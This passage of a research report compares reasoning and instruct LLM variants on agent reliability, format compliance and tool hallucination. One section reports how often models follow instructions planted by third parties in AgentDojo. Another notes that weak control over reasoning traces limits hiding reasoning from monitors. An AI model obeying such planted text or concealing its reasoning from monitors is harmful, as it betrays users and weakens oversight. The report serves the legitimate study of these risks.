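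Outcome consistency was uniformly low, and agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. They were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. The *Benchmark* page for GAIA on the Princeton team's online dashboard lists scores of 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.53 to 0.79 for their order, with every agent scoring higher on the mix. Resource scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, which corresponds to a typical variation of about 26% to 62% around the mean.

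Rabanser and colleagues sort the models into three types:

- **Reasoning:** Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, o1, and GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort
- **Frontier:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4
- **Efficient:** GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku

On average, the reasoning models were more reliable than the others, but their lead was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. They were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench, nor significantly more predictable on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Key Findings* page suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. That would be the first of the two effects, divergence, but caused by model size rather than thinking.

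The dashboard's scores for individual agents show that the τ-bench result can establish little. The table gives scores for three agents outside the reasoning type, taken from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Agent | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 |
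| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 |

The table's consistency scores fit three runs per task rather than the five in the protocol. With three runs, a task contributes 1 if all the runs agree and 1/9 if they don't. The scores are exactly what agents would get if their runs disagreed on 7, 6 and 5 of the 26 tasks, so agents with adjacent scores differ by one task. Each score has a standard error of about 0.07, so a reasoning model would need a large advantage for the difference to be distinguishable from noise.

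### Why the averages by type are weak evidence

The study compares groups of models, the weakest of the four designs described earlier. Four of the nine models outside the reasoning type date from 2024, compared with one of the six reasoning models, so the averages partly compare older models with newer ones. The types also don't cleanly separate thinking from not thinking, since the study classes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hybrid model, as "efficient". GPT-5.2 is the only model included both with and without reasoning, and comparing its two versions would be a better guide to the effect of thinking than the averages are.

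Rabanser and colleagues also used different sampling settings for the two kinds of model. They set the temperature to zero for the non-reasoning models, which makes a model choose the most probable token every time. These models' runs still varied a little, because tiny rounding differences on a busy server can change which token is most probable. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at the developers' default settings, which may add randomness to every token of a long reasoning trace.

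This confound probably puts the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Temperature zero removes most of the ordinary randomness from the other models, making them more consistent than they would be at normal settings, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Thinking might therefore improve consistency on τ-bench when both variants run at the same temperature. Still, the unequal comparison is realistic for an operator who can set the temperature to zero for the instruct variant but not for the reasoning variant.

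Two other features of the set-up could tend to narrow any real advantage of thinking. Runs had a time limit of five minutes on τ-bench and ten on GAIA, which a long trace is more likely to exceed. On GAIA, the scaffold also prompted every model to reason about the task before each action, so the non-reasoning models were reasoning in visible text too.

### How much of the outcome is settled before the agent thinks

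*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study with better controls, reached a less favourable result for thinking. It tested agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where the text an agent reads may contain an instruction planted by a third party. The experiment measured how often repeated runs made the same decision about whether to follow that instruction. That decision has real consequences, though it isn't the same as succeeding at the user's task.

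Jia and colleagues replayed each episode up to the point where the agent had just read the planted text. They then ran the agent from that state, usually eight times without thinking and four times with it. Any difference between runs from one state must have arisen after the agent read the text.

This allows them to split the variation in outcomes into two parts. Let p be the chance that the agent follows the instruction from a given state, and let m be the average of p over all states. The *law of total variance* gives

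m(1 − m) = variance of p between states + average of p(1 − p) within states

The researchers report V, the between-state part divided by the total. If V is 1, the state settles the outcome before the agent starts its response. If V is 0, every state carries the same risk and the outcome depends entirely on what happens afterwards. Two cases with two states each show the difference:

- Chances of 90% and 10%: 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09, so V = 0.64.
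- Chances of 50% and 50%: 0.25 = 0 + 0.25, so V = 0.

V measures outcome consistency C after allowing for the average rate m. For a given m, C is lowest when every task has the same chance, at (2m − 1)^2. V is the distance from that minimum to C, divided by the distance from the minimum to 1.

Across four sets of tasks, V for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.91 with thinking off to 0.62 with it on (95% confidence interval for the drop, 0.22 to 0.38). The share of states whose runs disagreed rose from 7% to 28%. Arrows in the table point from thinking off to thinking on.

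| Agent and tasks | V | Chance that two runs agree | Follows the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 0.91 → 0.66 | 0.95 → 0.83 | 60% → 38% |
| Qwen3-8B, Slack | 0.79 → 0.47 | 0.93 → 0.77 | 78% → 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, workspace | 0.88 → 0.46 | 0.99 → 0.94 | 8% → 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 0.90 → 0.35 | 0.95 → 0.68 | 49% → 44% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.81 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 94% → 69% |
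| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.53 → 0.30 | 0.95 → 0.65 | 6% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 0.52 → 0.39 | 0.77 → 0.81 | 62% → 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 13% → 12% |

Two runs of the same Qwen3 or Nemotron model agreed in 95–99% of cases on most tasks without thinking, and in 65–94% with thinking. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no thinking mode, agreed in 90%. SmolLM3-3B was inconsistent in both modes, so thinking had little room to make it less consistent.

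Unlike the Princeton study, this one controls for sampling settings. Qwen3's developers recommend different settings for its two modes, so Jia and colleagues also ran the non-thinking mode on the banking tasks with the settings recommended for thinking. V barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. Turning thinking on under those same settings lowered V to 0.66, so the extra variation comes from thinking and not from more random token selection.

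Trace length doesn't fully explain the drop in V either. On the banking tasks, the researchers tried three styles of planted instruction. Qwen3-8B produced traces of similar length for all three, with medians between 1,087 and 1,202 tokens, but thinking lowered V by 0.25 with one, 0.10 with another and 0.06 with the third. The researchers suggest that runs diverge most when the agent has a real conflict to weigh, though they have not tested this directly.

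That suggestion might also explain why the models in the study of disturbed traces recovered so well. A mathematics problem has one right answer that a model can check, and checking brings different runs back to the same answer. A model weighing two instructions that both look legitimate has no such check, so small differences early in the trace can decide the outcome.

The outcome is decided gradually during the trace. For banking states whose runs disagreed, the researchers cut each trace partway through and generated four continuations. The first 30% of the trace settled 36% of the variation that remained when thinking began, and the first 70% settled 62%. The trace therefore plays a part in the decision, since a decision fixed before the trace began would be the same whatever the model wrote.

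Thinking also changes which situations are risky. Qwen3-8B's chance of following the instruction from each state correlated at only 0.61 between its thinking and non-thinking modes, compared with 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed. An operator who knows which cases an instruct variant gets wrong can't assume that the reasoning variant will fail on the same ones.

### When a change in consistency reflects a change in the average

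Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't fit the pattern for Qwen3 and Nemotron. Its runs agreed slightly more often with thinking on (0.81) than with it off (0.77), even though V fell. The published figures imply that the increase came from the Slack tasks, where agreement rose from about 0.83 to 0.99, while agreement on the banking tasks fell from about 0.72 to 0.66. On Slack, thinking raised the rate of following the planted instruction from 83% to 98%, so nearly all runs made the same mistake.

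Nemotron shows the reverse. Without thinking, it rarely followed planted instructions, so its runs nearly always agreed. With thinking, it followed them 51% of the time, close to the 50% rate at which runs can disagree most. This higher rate explains only part of the drop in agreement. Nemotron's behaviour also became less settled, as shown by V, which separates the two effects and fell from 0.53 to 0.30.

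Thinking lowered the rate of following planted instructions in the two Qwen3 models and raised it in Nemotron and Gemini. The result for consistency was more general, as V fell or stayed level in nearly every comparison. The exception was Gemini on the Slack tasks alone, where the rate was so close to 100% that V means little. The drop in V for Gemini on both sets of tasks combined could be due to chance, as its confidence interval just includes zero.

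These results may not hold for agents in general, because they come from one benchmark and most of the models are small. All the models with a thinking switch started from states that Qwen3-8B had produced with thinking off, which the reasoning variants might not have reached themselves. If a reasoning variant tends to avoid difficult situations, this design would miss that benefit.

Testing an agent can also require more runs when thinking is on. With thinking off, one run per task was enough to identify Qwen3-8B's more common outcome with 90% reliability. With thinking on, this took 3 to 11 runs on three of the four sets of tasks, and 17 runs for Nemotron on banking. On the travel tasks, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of following instructions by 4.6 percentage points, but a comparison based on one run per task would show an increase 14% of the time.

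### A test where thinking did not reduce consistency

On short questions with clear answers, thinking does not seem to reduce consistency. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions that are easy for people but invite a hasty mistake. One question is whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to get a boat repaired. The right answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock, but the short distance makes walking tempting.

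Tang counts a question as consistent only if the model answers it correctly every time. This is pass^k rather than outcome consistency, so a question that always gets the same wrong answer does not count as consistent. The stated method is ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 responses per model imply three.

| Model | Correct responses | Questions always right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking on | 80.3% | 74% | 6.3 points |
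| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 77.3% | 71% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.4, thinking on | 74.0% | 64% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4, thinking off | 70.7% | 63% | 7.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking was the most consistent of the eight models, but it always got right only three more questions out of 100 than it did without thinking. The number it got right only some of the time did not change. For GPT-5.4, thinking produced 10 more correct responses out of 300 but only one more question that the model always got right, so most of its improvement was on questions it got right some of the time.

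The averages don't show that thinking raised accuracy on some kinds of question and lowered it on others. On questions that depend on social context, thinking raised accuracy by 33.3 percentage points for Claude and 26.7 for GPT-5.4. On questions about everyday physics, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points and left Claude's unchanged. Each category has only five questions, and a change of 26.7 points is a difference of four responses out of 15.

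*BrainBench* questions involve no tools and only one response, so repeated runs have little chance to diverge. When an agent takes different actions in two runs, it also sees different results, which can widen a small initial difference. *BrainBench* is therefore evidence against the idea that thinking always makes answers less stable, but it provides little evidence about long tasks.

### Consistently wrong

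An agent can also score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently, as the GAIA scores show. Princeton lists 15 agents with success rates from 12.9% to 79.2%. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest in the table. Agents with success rates between 30% and 63% score from 0.58 to 0.76.

Part of this pattern comes from how outcome consistency is calculated. An agent that succeeds 12.9% of the time can't score below (0.258 − 1)^2, or 0.55, while one that succeeds half the time can score as low as 0. Rescaling the GAIA scores in the same way as V, to allow for each agent's average, moves the least accurate agent from joint first to eleventh. The Princeton team suggests that smaller models often look as consistent as larger ones because they have fewer ways to solve a task, but another possible reason is that they fail more tasks every time.

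Rabanser and colleagues found that some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they failed those tasks so regularly. Consistency also depends on the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, where the tools and procedures leave fewer ways to proceed.

Agents with similar accuracy can still differ in consistency. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the GAIA tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.60, while another agent in the table solved 68.5% with a consistency of 0.84.

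An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku had an outcome consistency of 0.761, only slightly below GPT-5.2's, but it completed about a fifth of its tasks. A judge model also found that Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of the cases Princeton scored. The rules included checking a customer's identity and refunding the right amount.

A lower outcome consistency therefore isn't always worse for an operator choosing between the two variants. Suppose the instruct variant fails a task every time and the reasoning variant solves it in half its runs. Outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, while pass^3 rises from 0 to 0.125. If the reasoning variant instead solved the task in 90% of its runs, pass^3 would be 0.73, but outcome consistency would be 0.64, still lower than for the instruct variant that always failed.

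## Which variant keeps better to formats and instructions?

An agent can choose the right action and still fail because it writes the action in the wrong format. The programs that read its output require an exact structure, and operators add their own rules, such as a limit on the number of searches. Thinking lets a model plan how to meet these requirements, but it also adds text that can end up in the wrong place. In the best comparisons, turning thinking on often changes which rules a model breaks more than how many it breaks.

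### How software reads a tool call

A model writes tool calls in a format it learned in training, as the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains in *Better Models*. The serving software first joins the system prompt, the conversation and the tool descriptions into one prompt, with special markers between the parts. The model writes its own markers when it calls a tool. The software uses these markers to extract the function's name and arguments from the output, then checks the arguments against the tool's *schema*, a formal list of the fields it accepts. If the check fails, the scaffold usually returns an error and the model tries again.

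A reasoning variant needs one more step. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, separates the thinking trace from the answer and looks for tool calls only in the answer, according to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* guide. NVIDIA's Dynamo software works in the same order. This is sensible, because a model may draft several calls while thinking and the scaffold should run only the final one. But the software then relies on the marker that ends the trace, which creates new ways to fail:

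- If the model never writes the end marker, the software may treat the whole output as thinking and find no call in it.
- If reasoning spills into the answer, it can break a format that allows nothing else, and the scaffold could even run a call that the model had only been considering.
- If the trace uses up the token limit, the call may be cut short. With a limit of 4,000 tokens and a trace of 3,950, a call that needs 120 tokens will lose its closing brackets, and the software will reject it.

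For some models, vLLM can cap the length of the reasoning trace separately from the rest of the output. When the trace reaches the cap, vLLM inserts the end-of-thinking marker, which leaves the model room to write a tool call. The call may be correctly formatted but contain the wrong arguments, because the model had not finished working them out.

An instruct variant avoids these problems, but its tool calls can still fail. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Moonshot AI's instruct model Kimi K2 on 4,000 test requests. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all of which fit their schemas. On vLLM, only 218 valid calls came through at first. The software had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text. The parser also expected call labels such as "functions.search:2" and discarded calls with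 labels like "search:2". After repairs, the model made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 (76%) were valid.

Thinking played no part in any of this. A researcher who ran an instruct variant on the faulty set-up and a reasoning variant on a sound one would have wrongly credited thinking with a huge improvement. Moonshot now tests how accurately other companies' services handle its models' tool calls, as it describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. NVIDIA separately counts the failures its own software causes.

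A malformed call ends the run under a stopping rule like DeepSeek's, but not if the scaffold prompts the model to try again. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) tested each model as an agent in simulated physical environments for 1,503 episodes. One small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, made format errors in 1,351 episodes and later returned to valid calls in all of them. So an operator needs to know both how often errors occur and how the scaffold handles them.

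### The same rules with thinking on and off

The most detailed comparison of instruction-following uses IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as "use no commas". In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models with thinking on and off. For Qwen3, both modes used the same weights and the same prompt, except that the prompt ended with an empty thinking block when thinking was off. The program checked only the final answer, which had to meet every rule in the prompt to pass.

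| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) | Prompts that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | −3.52 | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | −2.40 | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | −1.30 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | −0.55 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | −2.22 | 11.5% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | +1.66 | 24.4% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | +3.33 | 21.6% |
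| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0.00 | 23.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | +1.48 | 18.9% |

Thinking slightly lowered the pass rate of every Qwen3 model, consistent with earlier findings such as those of *When Thinking Fails*. It raised the pass rate of three Hunyuan models and left the fourth unchanged. These averages are weak evidence either way, because none of the nine differences is statistically significant by itself under the standard test for paired results, although the pass rate fell for all five Qwen3 models.

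Thinking also changed more results than the averages show. In Qwen3-8B, it turned failures into passes on 5.2% of the prompts and passes into failures on 6.5%, so more than a tenth of the results changed, but the average fell by only 1.3 points.

### Rules that need planning and rules that need precision

To find a pattern in these flips, Senthil Kumar looked at how thinking affected Qwen3's compliance with each of IFEval's 25 rule types and sorted the types into three groups.

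*Planning* rules apply to the answer as a whole. There are five types, including a minimum word count. A model asked for at least 300 words can use its reasoning trace to divide the answer into parts and set a length for each. Across all Qwen3 results, thinking raised the pass rate on these rules by 5.3 points.

The nine types of *precision* rules concern exact form, and a single slip breaks them. For example, a 400-word answer with one comma fails a ban on commas. Thinking lowered the pass rate on these rules by 8.5 points.

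The other 11 types showed no consistent direction of change and form a *neutral* group, with an average change of +0.6 points. This group includes the instruction to answer in JSON, which is the rule most like a tool call.

The Qwen3 figures can establish only so much because the rule types were grouped after the results were known. A type of rule counted as a precision rule because thinking had consistently lowered its pass rate, so the group was bound to show a decline. The group names also don't fit perfectly. Writing a set number of paragraphs requires counting but is in the neutral group, while answering in a given language counts as precision.

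The Hunyuan models provide a better test, because Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before applying them to this family. In all four models, thinking improved planning by 10.6 to 20.1 points and worsened precision by 5.3 to 9.6 points. The split therefore isn't just a product of how the study sorted the Qwen3 results, though the evidence still comes from one benchmark and two model families.

Longer answers might explain the decline in precision, because they offer more chances to write a stray comma. The typical answer hardly changed in length, but a few became much longer, raising the average by 11 to 67 words depending on the model. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the precision penalty shrank from 8.5 points to 1.6 among pairs within 30% of each other's length and 2.3 among pairs within 10%. The planning gain stayed between 3.6 and 4.7 points.

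However, matching by length may remove too much. It drops the pairs in which thinking changed the length most, and sometimes the failure itself changes the length. For example, one precision rule requires the model to repeat the user's request before answering. An answer that leaves out the repetition fails and is also shorter, so the comparison may exclude it. The penalty not explained by length could therefore be larger than 2 points.

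### A rule in the trace may not reach the answer

Thinking about a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems with at least 300 words in total. It planned 150 words for each in its trace and ended its answer with "Word count: 300", but the answer had only 247 words. In another, Qwen3-4B had to use the letter "i" fewer than six times. It checked planned headings letter by letter and reported a total of five, but the letter appeared 69 times in the answer.

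To see how common this was, Senthil Kumar used a second model to score how closely each trace dealt with the rule, then compared the scores with the results. The correlation with success was about 0.02 for planning rules, −0.05 for precision rules and 0.15 for neutral ones. The scoring model was trained to rank search results, so it measured whether a passage was relevant, not whether its reasoning was sound. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that an action will follow a rule because the trace mentions it.

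A further experiment looked for the point where the two modes diverge. It took the internal values the network computes while reading the prompt in the mode that passed, and copied them into the run that failed. In 52% of the 156 precision failures tested and 31% of the 59 planning failures, at least one such copy made the failed run pass. Senthil Kumar takes this to suggest that the planning benefits depend more on the trace itself.

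The design casts doubt on that conclusion. Qwen3's two prompts are identical until the empty thinking block at the end, and the model processes text from left to right, so the copied values should have been almost the same as the ones they replaced. If so, the rescues may come from tiny rounding differences, and many of the failures might have reversed on a second run in the same mode. The flip rates of 10–20% would then overstate the effect of thinking itself.

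### Rules about using tools

IFEval involves no tools, but *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in both modes on 200 tool-use tasks, which averaged seven kinds of rule each. In one task, the agent has to find out whether a monument is older than the telephone. It may call one tool only once, must call it before another tool, and must end its answer with a full stop. A program checks every step and tells the agent when it has broken a rule.

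The researchers report two success rates. The strict rate counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking any rule. The lenient rate also counts tasks in which the agent broke a rule but corrected itself. Arrows point from thinking off to thinking on.

| Model | Strict success | Lenient success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 18.2% | 20.3% → 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.2% → 16.5% | 18.2% → 22.8% |
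| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% → 14.8% | 34.5% → 34.2% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 10.0% → 14.8% | 18.2% → 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 7.0% → 10.7% | 21.3% → 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.2% → 10.5% | 19.0% → 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.5% → 9.0% | 17.0% → 18.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.0% → 8.2% | 11.5% → 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.7% → 7.7% | 22.7% → 21.3% |

Strict success rose in seven models and fell in two. The scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.9 points, so the changes for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and o3 are too small to mean much. The o3 figures may not compare thinking with no thinking, since OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 could not skip reasoning. The larger gains suggest that thinking tends to help when an agent must keep track of several rules throughout a task, which is similar to the IFEval result for planning rules.

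With thinking, GPT-5.1 followed the limits on individual tools better but exceeded the overall limit on calls much more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that it planned its use of the restricted tools more carefully but also explored more.

The researchers attribute the losses in Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 to overthinking. These models sometimes rewrote values supplied in the prompt, then changed correct values while trying to repair the mistake. In one task, Kimi K2.5 had to look up the location of a clash between Israel and Palestine. Without thinking, it tried the two places named in the question and found the answer, but with thinking it inferred other locations and found nothing.

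Thinking also had mixed effects on how well models responded to error messages. With thinking, four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, corrected a noticeably larger share of their rule violations, but others showed no improvement or got worse. Seed-2.0-Pro received an instruction from the program to call certain tools in parallel, but reasoned in its trace that it had already called one of them and did not need to call it again. A scaffold that returns detailed errors will therefore help some reasoning variants more than others.

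### Valid output with and without constrained decoding

Developers don't have to rely on the model to produce valid output. With *constrained decoding*, the software blocks any token that would break the required format, and the model chooses among the rest:

P(token, constrained) ∝ P(token) if the token keeps the output valid, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model has written every field that a tool accepts, and it now gives a 60% chance to a comma, which would start another field, and 40% to the closing bracket. Without a constraint on the output format, it would go wrong 60% of the time. The constraint rules out the comma, so the bracket's chance becomes 100%. For a reasoning variant on vLLM, the constraint starts only after the reasoning trace ends, so the trace can take any form.

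*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested constrained decoding on six open-weight models, which answered mathematics, science and logic questions in JSON and three other formats. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% overall, and from 65.0% to 96.2% for JSON. For Qwen3-8B, which was already better at following formats, the share rose from 77.6% to 95.6%. All these figures were measured with thinking off, so they don't show whether thinking makes valid output more or less likely.

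Few studies compare the two variants directly on this point. The IFEval results for JSON did not consistently favor either variant, and Ye and colleagues found that errors such as missing arguments were less common than other rule violations. The evidence lacks a count of malformed tool calls from one model in both modes, with and without constrained decoding. Constrained decoding prevents most format errors, so the variants' rates of valid calls probably differ less when a scaffold uses it.

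Valid output can still contain a wrong answer, and the evidence suggests that thinking helps preserve accuracy when a format is required. A request for a particular format lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 5 to 11 points on the three sets of questions when the model did not think first, but raised it by 1 to 2 points when it did. Qwen3-32B lost 6 to 7 points without thinking and at most 1 with it. Lee and colleagues explain that a format request tends to shorten the visible reasoning, whereas a reasoning variant has done most of its reasoning before it begins the formatted answer. Fewer than 3% of the sentences in the reasoning traces mentioned the format.

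When answers had to follow a required format, thinking significantly raised accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. Thinking did not restore the quality of longer writing when the models had to produce it in LaTeX, a notation for typeset documents. Three of the four commercial models tested lost little or no accuracy from format requests even without thinking, provided the software didn't also constrain their output. The researchers warn against applying their results to tool calls, where the format often carries part of the task's meaning.

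An instruct variant does worst when the format leaves it no room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini hard mathematics problems and made it submit each answer through a forced tool call. The model could write only the call's arguments, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with about 60% when it could reason in ordinary text. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the same risk for very small models, which may have to put their intermediate steps into fields designed for other software. Checking the output against the schema won't catch these errors, because the format is valid.

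*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaced JSON with a plain-language list of tools, in which the model wrote "yes" or "no" beside each one. Across ten models, this raised the share of correct tool choices from 69.1% to 87.5%. The models also had to write out their thoughts first in the new format, so some of the improvement may come from reasoning rather than from dropping JSON. The tools took no arguments, which made the task much simpler than most real calls. Kimi K2, an instruct model, gained more than 50 points, while GPT-5, a reasoning model, gained 6.2, but comparing models across families gives only weak evidence about thinking.

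### When a newer model handles a tool worse

A stronger model isn't always better at following a particular schema. In July 2026, Ronacher investigated a fault in Pi, a coding agent whose edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with two fields, the old text and the new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added extra fields, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase", and Pi rejected the calls. Older Claude models did not do this. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the two real fields were correct to the last character.

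A simple request to edit a file didn't trigger the fault, but Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when continuing one user's long session. Removing earlier thinking from the session halved the failure rate. Turning on Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to use constrained decoding, stopped the failures.

Ronacher did not compare thinking on with thinking off, so these tests can't show that reasoning variants are worse at following tool schemas. Removing old traces comes closest to testing the effect of thinking, but it also shortens the context and changes what the model sees before it writes the call. The tests also relied on transcripts from one user, and Ronacher gives approximate rates without the number of attempts.

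He suspects that training is the cause. The edit tool in Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, has a simpler structure and one optional extra field. Claude Code also silently removes unknown fields and repairs other small mistakes. If newer models were trained in a similar environment, they could earn full reward for slightly malformed calls and learn to expect an extra field. The invented fields appeared just after a long passage of text, where the model can either close the entry or add something else. This explanation fits the pattern, but Anthropic hasn't published the training details that would confirm it.

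Other developers' models show similar reversals. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5% on mathematics problems when the software enforced an XML format, while the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt. The newer model often filled the answer field with a placeholder. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), models called tools by writing Python code. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the characters "\n" where it should have started a new line, so its longer programs crashed, while GPT-5-nano followed the same instructions correctly. In both cases, the difference between model versions was larger than most of the effects of thinking on instruction-following.

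### Instructions about the trace itself

Some operators want rules to apply to the trace as well. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested this with 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each came with one of six instructions:

- reason in a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end with an exact disclaimer
- write in JSON
- use only capital letters
- use no commas

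Six open-weight reasoning models complied with the instruction in an average of 15.6% of their thinking traces when they had to apply it there. When they had to write their reasoning in the visible answer and apply the instruction to that, they complied in an average of 57.3% of answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 had the highest compliance in answers, at 78.7%, but complied in only 25.0% of its traces.

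Even the low figure for traces includes some that would have complied without the instruction. The researchers set the word limit so that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces would already meet it. Of the 52 prompts that named a language, 14 asked for English, so a model that always thinks in English would have complied with 27% of them. DeepSeek-R1, however, always used the language requested. All six models scored zero on the JSON and capital-letter instructions.

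When a trace broke the instruction, Kwon and colleagues pointed this out and asked the model to try again. Compliance rose by 16.6 points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. Extra training on compliant traces raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With still more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports that models still largely fail at such instructions, and describes this as reassuring for safety. A model with little control over its trace should be less able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. The paper also cites evidence that larger models have more control, so this protection may weaken.

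This matters when a program reads the trace, for example to store each step as JSON, or when a reviewer needs it in a particular language, but not when a pipeline discards the trace and uses only the final call. An operator who needs the reasoning in a set format or language should ask for a formatted explanation in the visible answer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote valid JSON there in 75% of cases, though Kwon and colleagues tested it in ordinary chat, not as part of an agent. A cap in the serving software limits the trace's length more dependably than an instruction, because it works whether or not the model complies.

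## Which variant knows when not to call a tool?

A correctly formatted tool call can still be the wrong action. In one test, researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to move a vehicle onto another highway because of road construction, but the only tool it had was one that updates the calibration of the vehicle's sensors. The model should have explained that it had no suitable tool. Instead, it called the calibration tool. The call was well formed and named a real function, so a scaffold would have run it.

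*Tool hallucination* means inventing a tool, or using an irrelevant one, when the right tool is missing. The agent should instead *abstain*, by declining or by asking the user for what it lacks. The opposite error is a *missed call*, where the agent has the right tool and doesn't use it. An agent that never calls a tool would never hallucinate one, so a fair comparison of the two variants has to count both errors.

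### The Reasoning Trap

The vehicle request comes from SimpleToolHalluBench, a benchmark that Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built for *The Reasoning Trap* to test whether reasoning worsens tool hallucination. They chose 296 tools and had a ChatGPT model write two requests for each. In the no-tool condition, the request names a function, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address, but the agent has no tools. In the distractor condition, the request describes a task without naming a function, and the agent has one irrelevant tool. Human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory.

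DeepSeek-R1 then judged the responses. A response counted as a hallucination if it claimed that the missing tool existed, used or invented a tool, or answered the question, since the model had to make the answer up. For example, one model without any tools gave a restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues compared models with more and less reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic tool-use tasks with ReCall, a method in which the model thinks before it calls a tool. They also tested distilled models, separate checkpoints, and Qwen3 with thinking on and off. Arrows in the table point from the instruct variant to the reasoning variant.

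| Comparison | Models | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Distillation | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Separate checkpoints | Qwen3-4B-2507 | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Separate checkpoints | Qwen3-235B-2507 | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
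| Separate checkpoints | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Separate checkpoints | Kimi K2 | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |
| Thinking switch | Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Thinking switch | Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

All 18 rates rose. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools, also raised both rates as training went on, so practice at calling tools can't be the only cause.

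### Training with and without a thinking step

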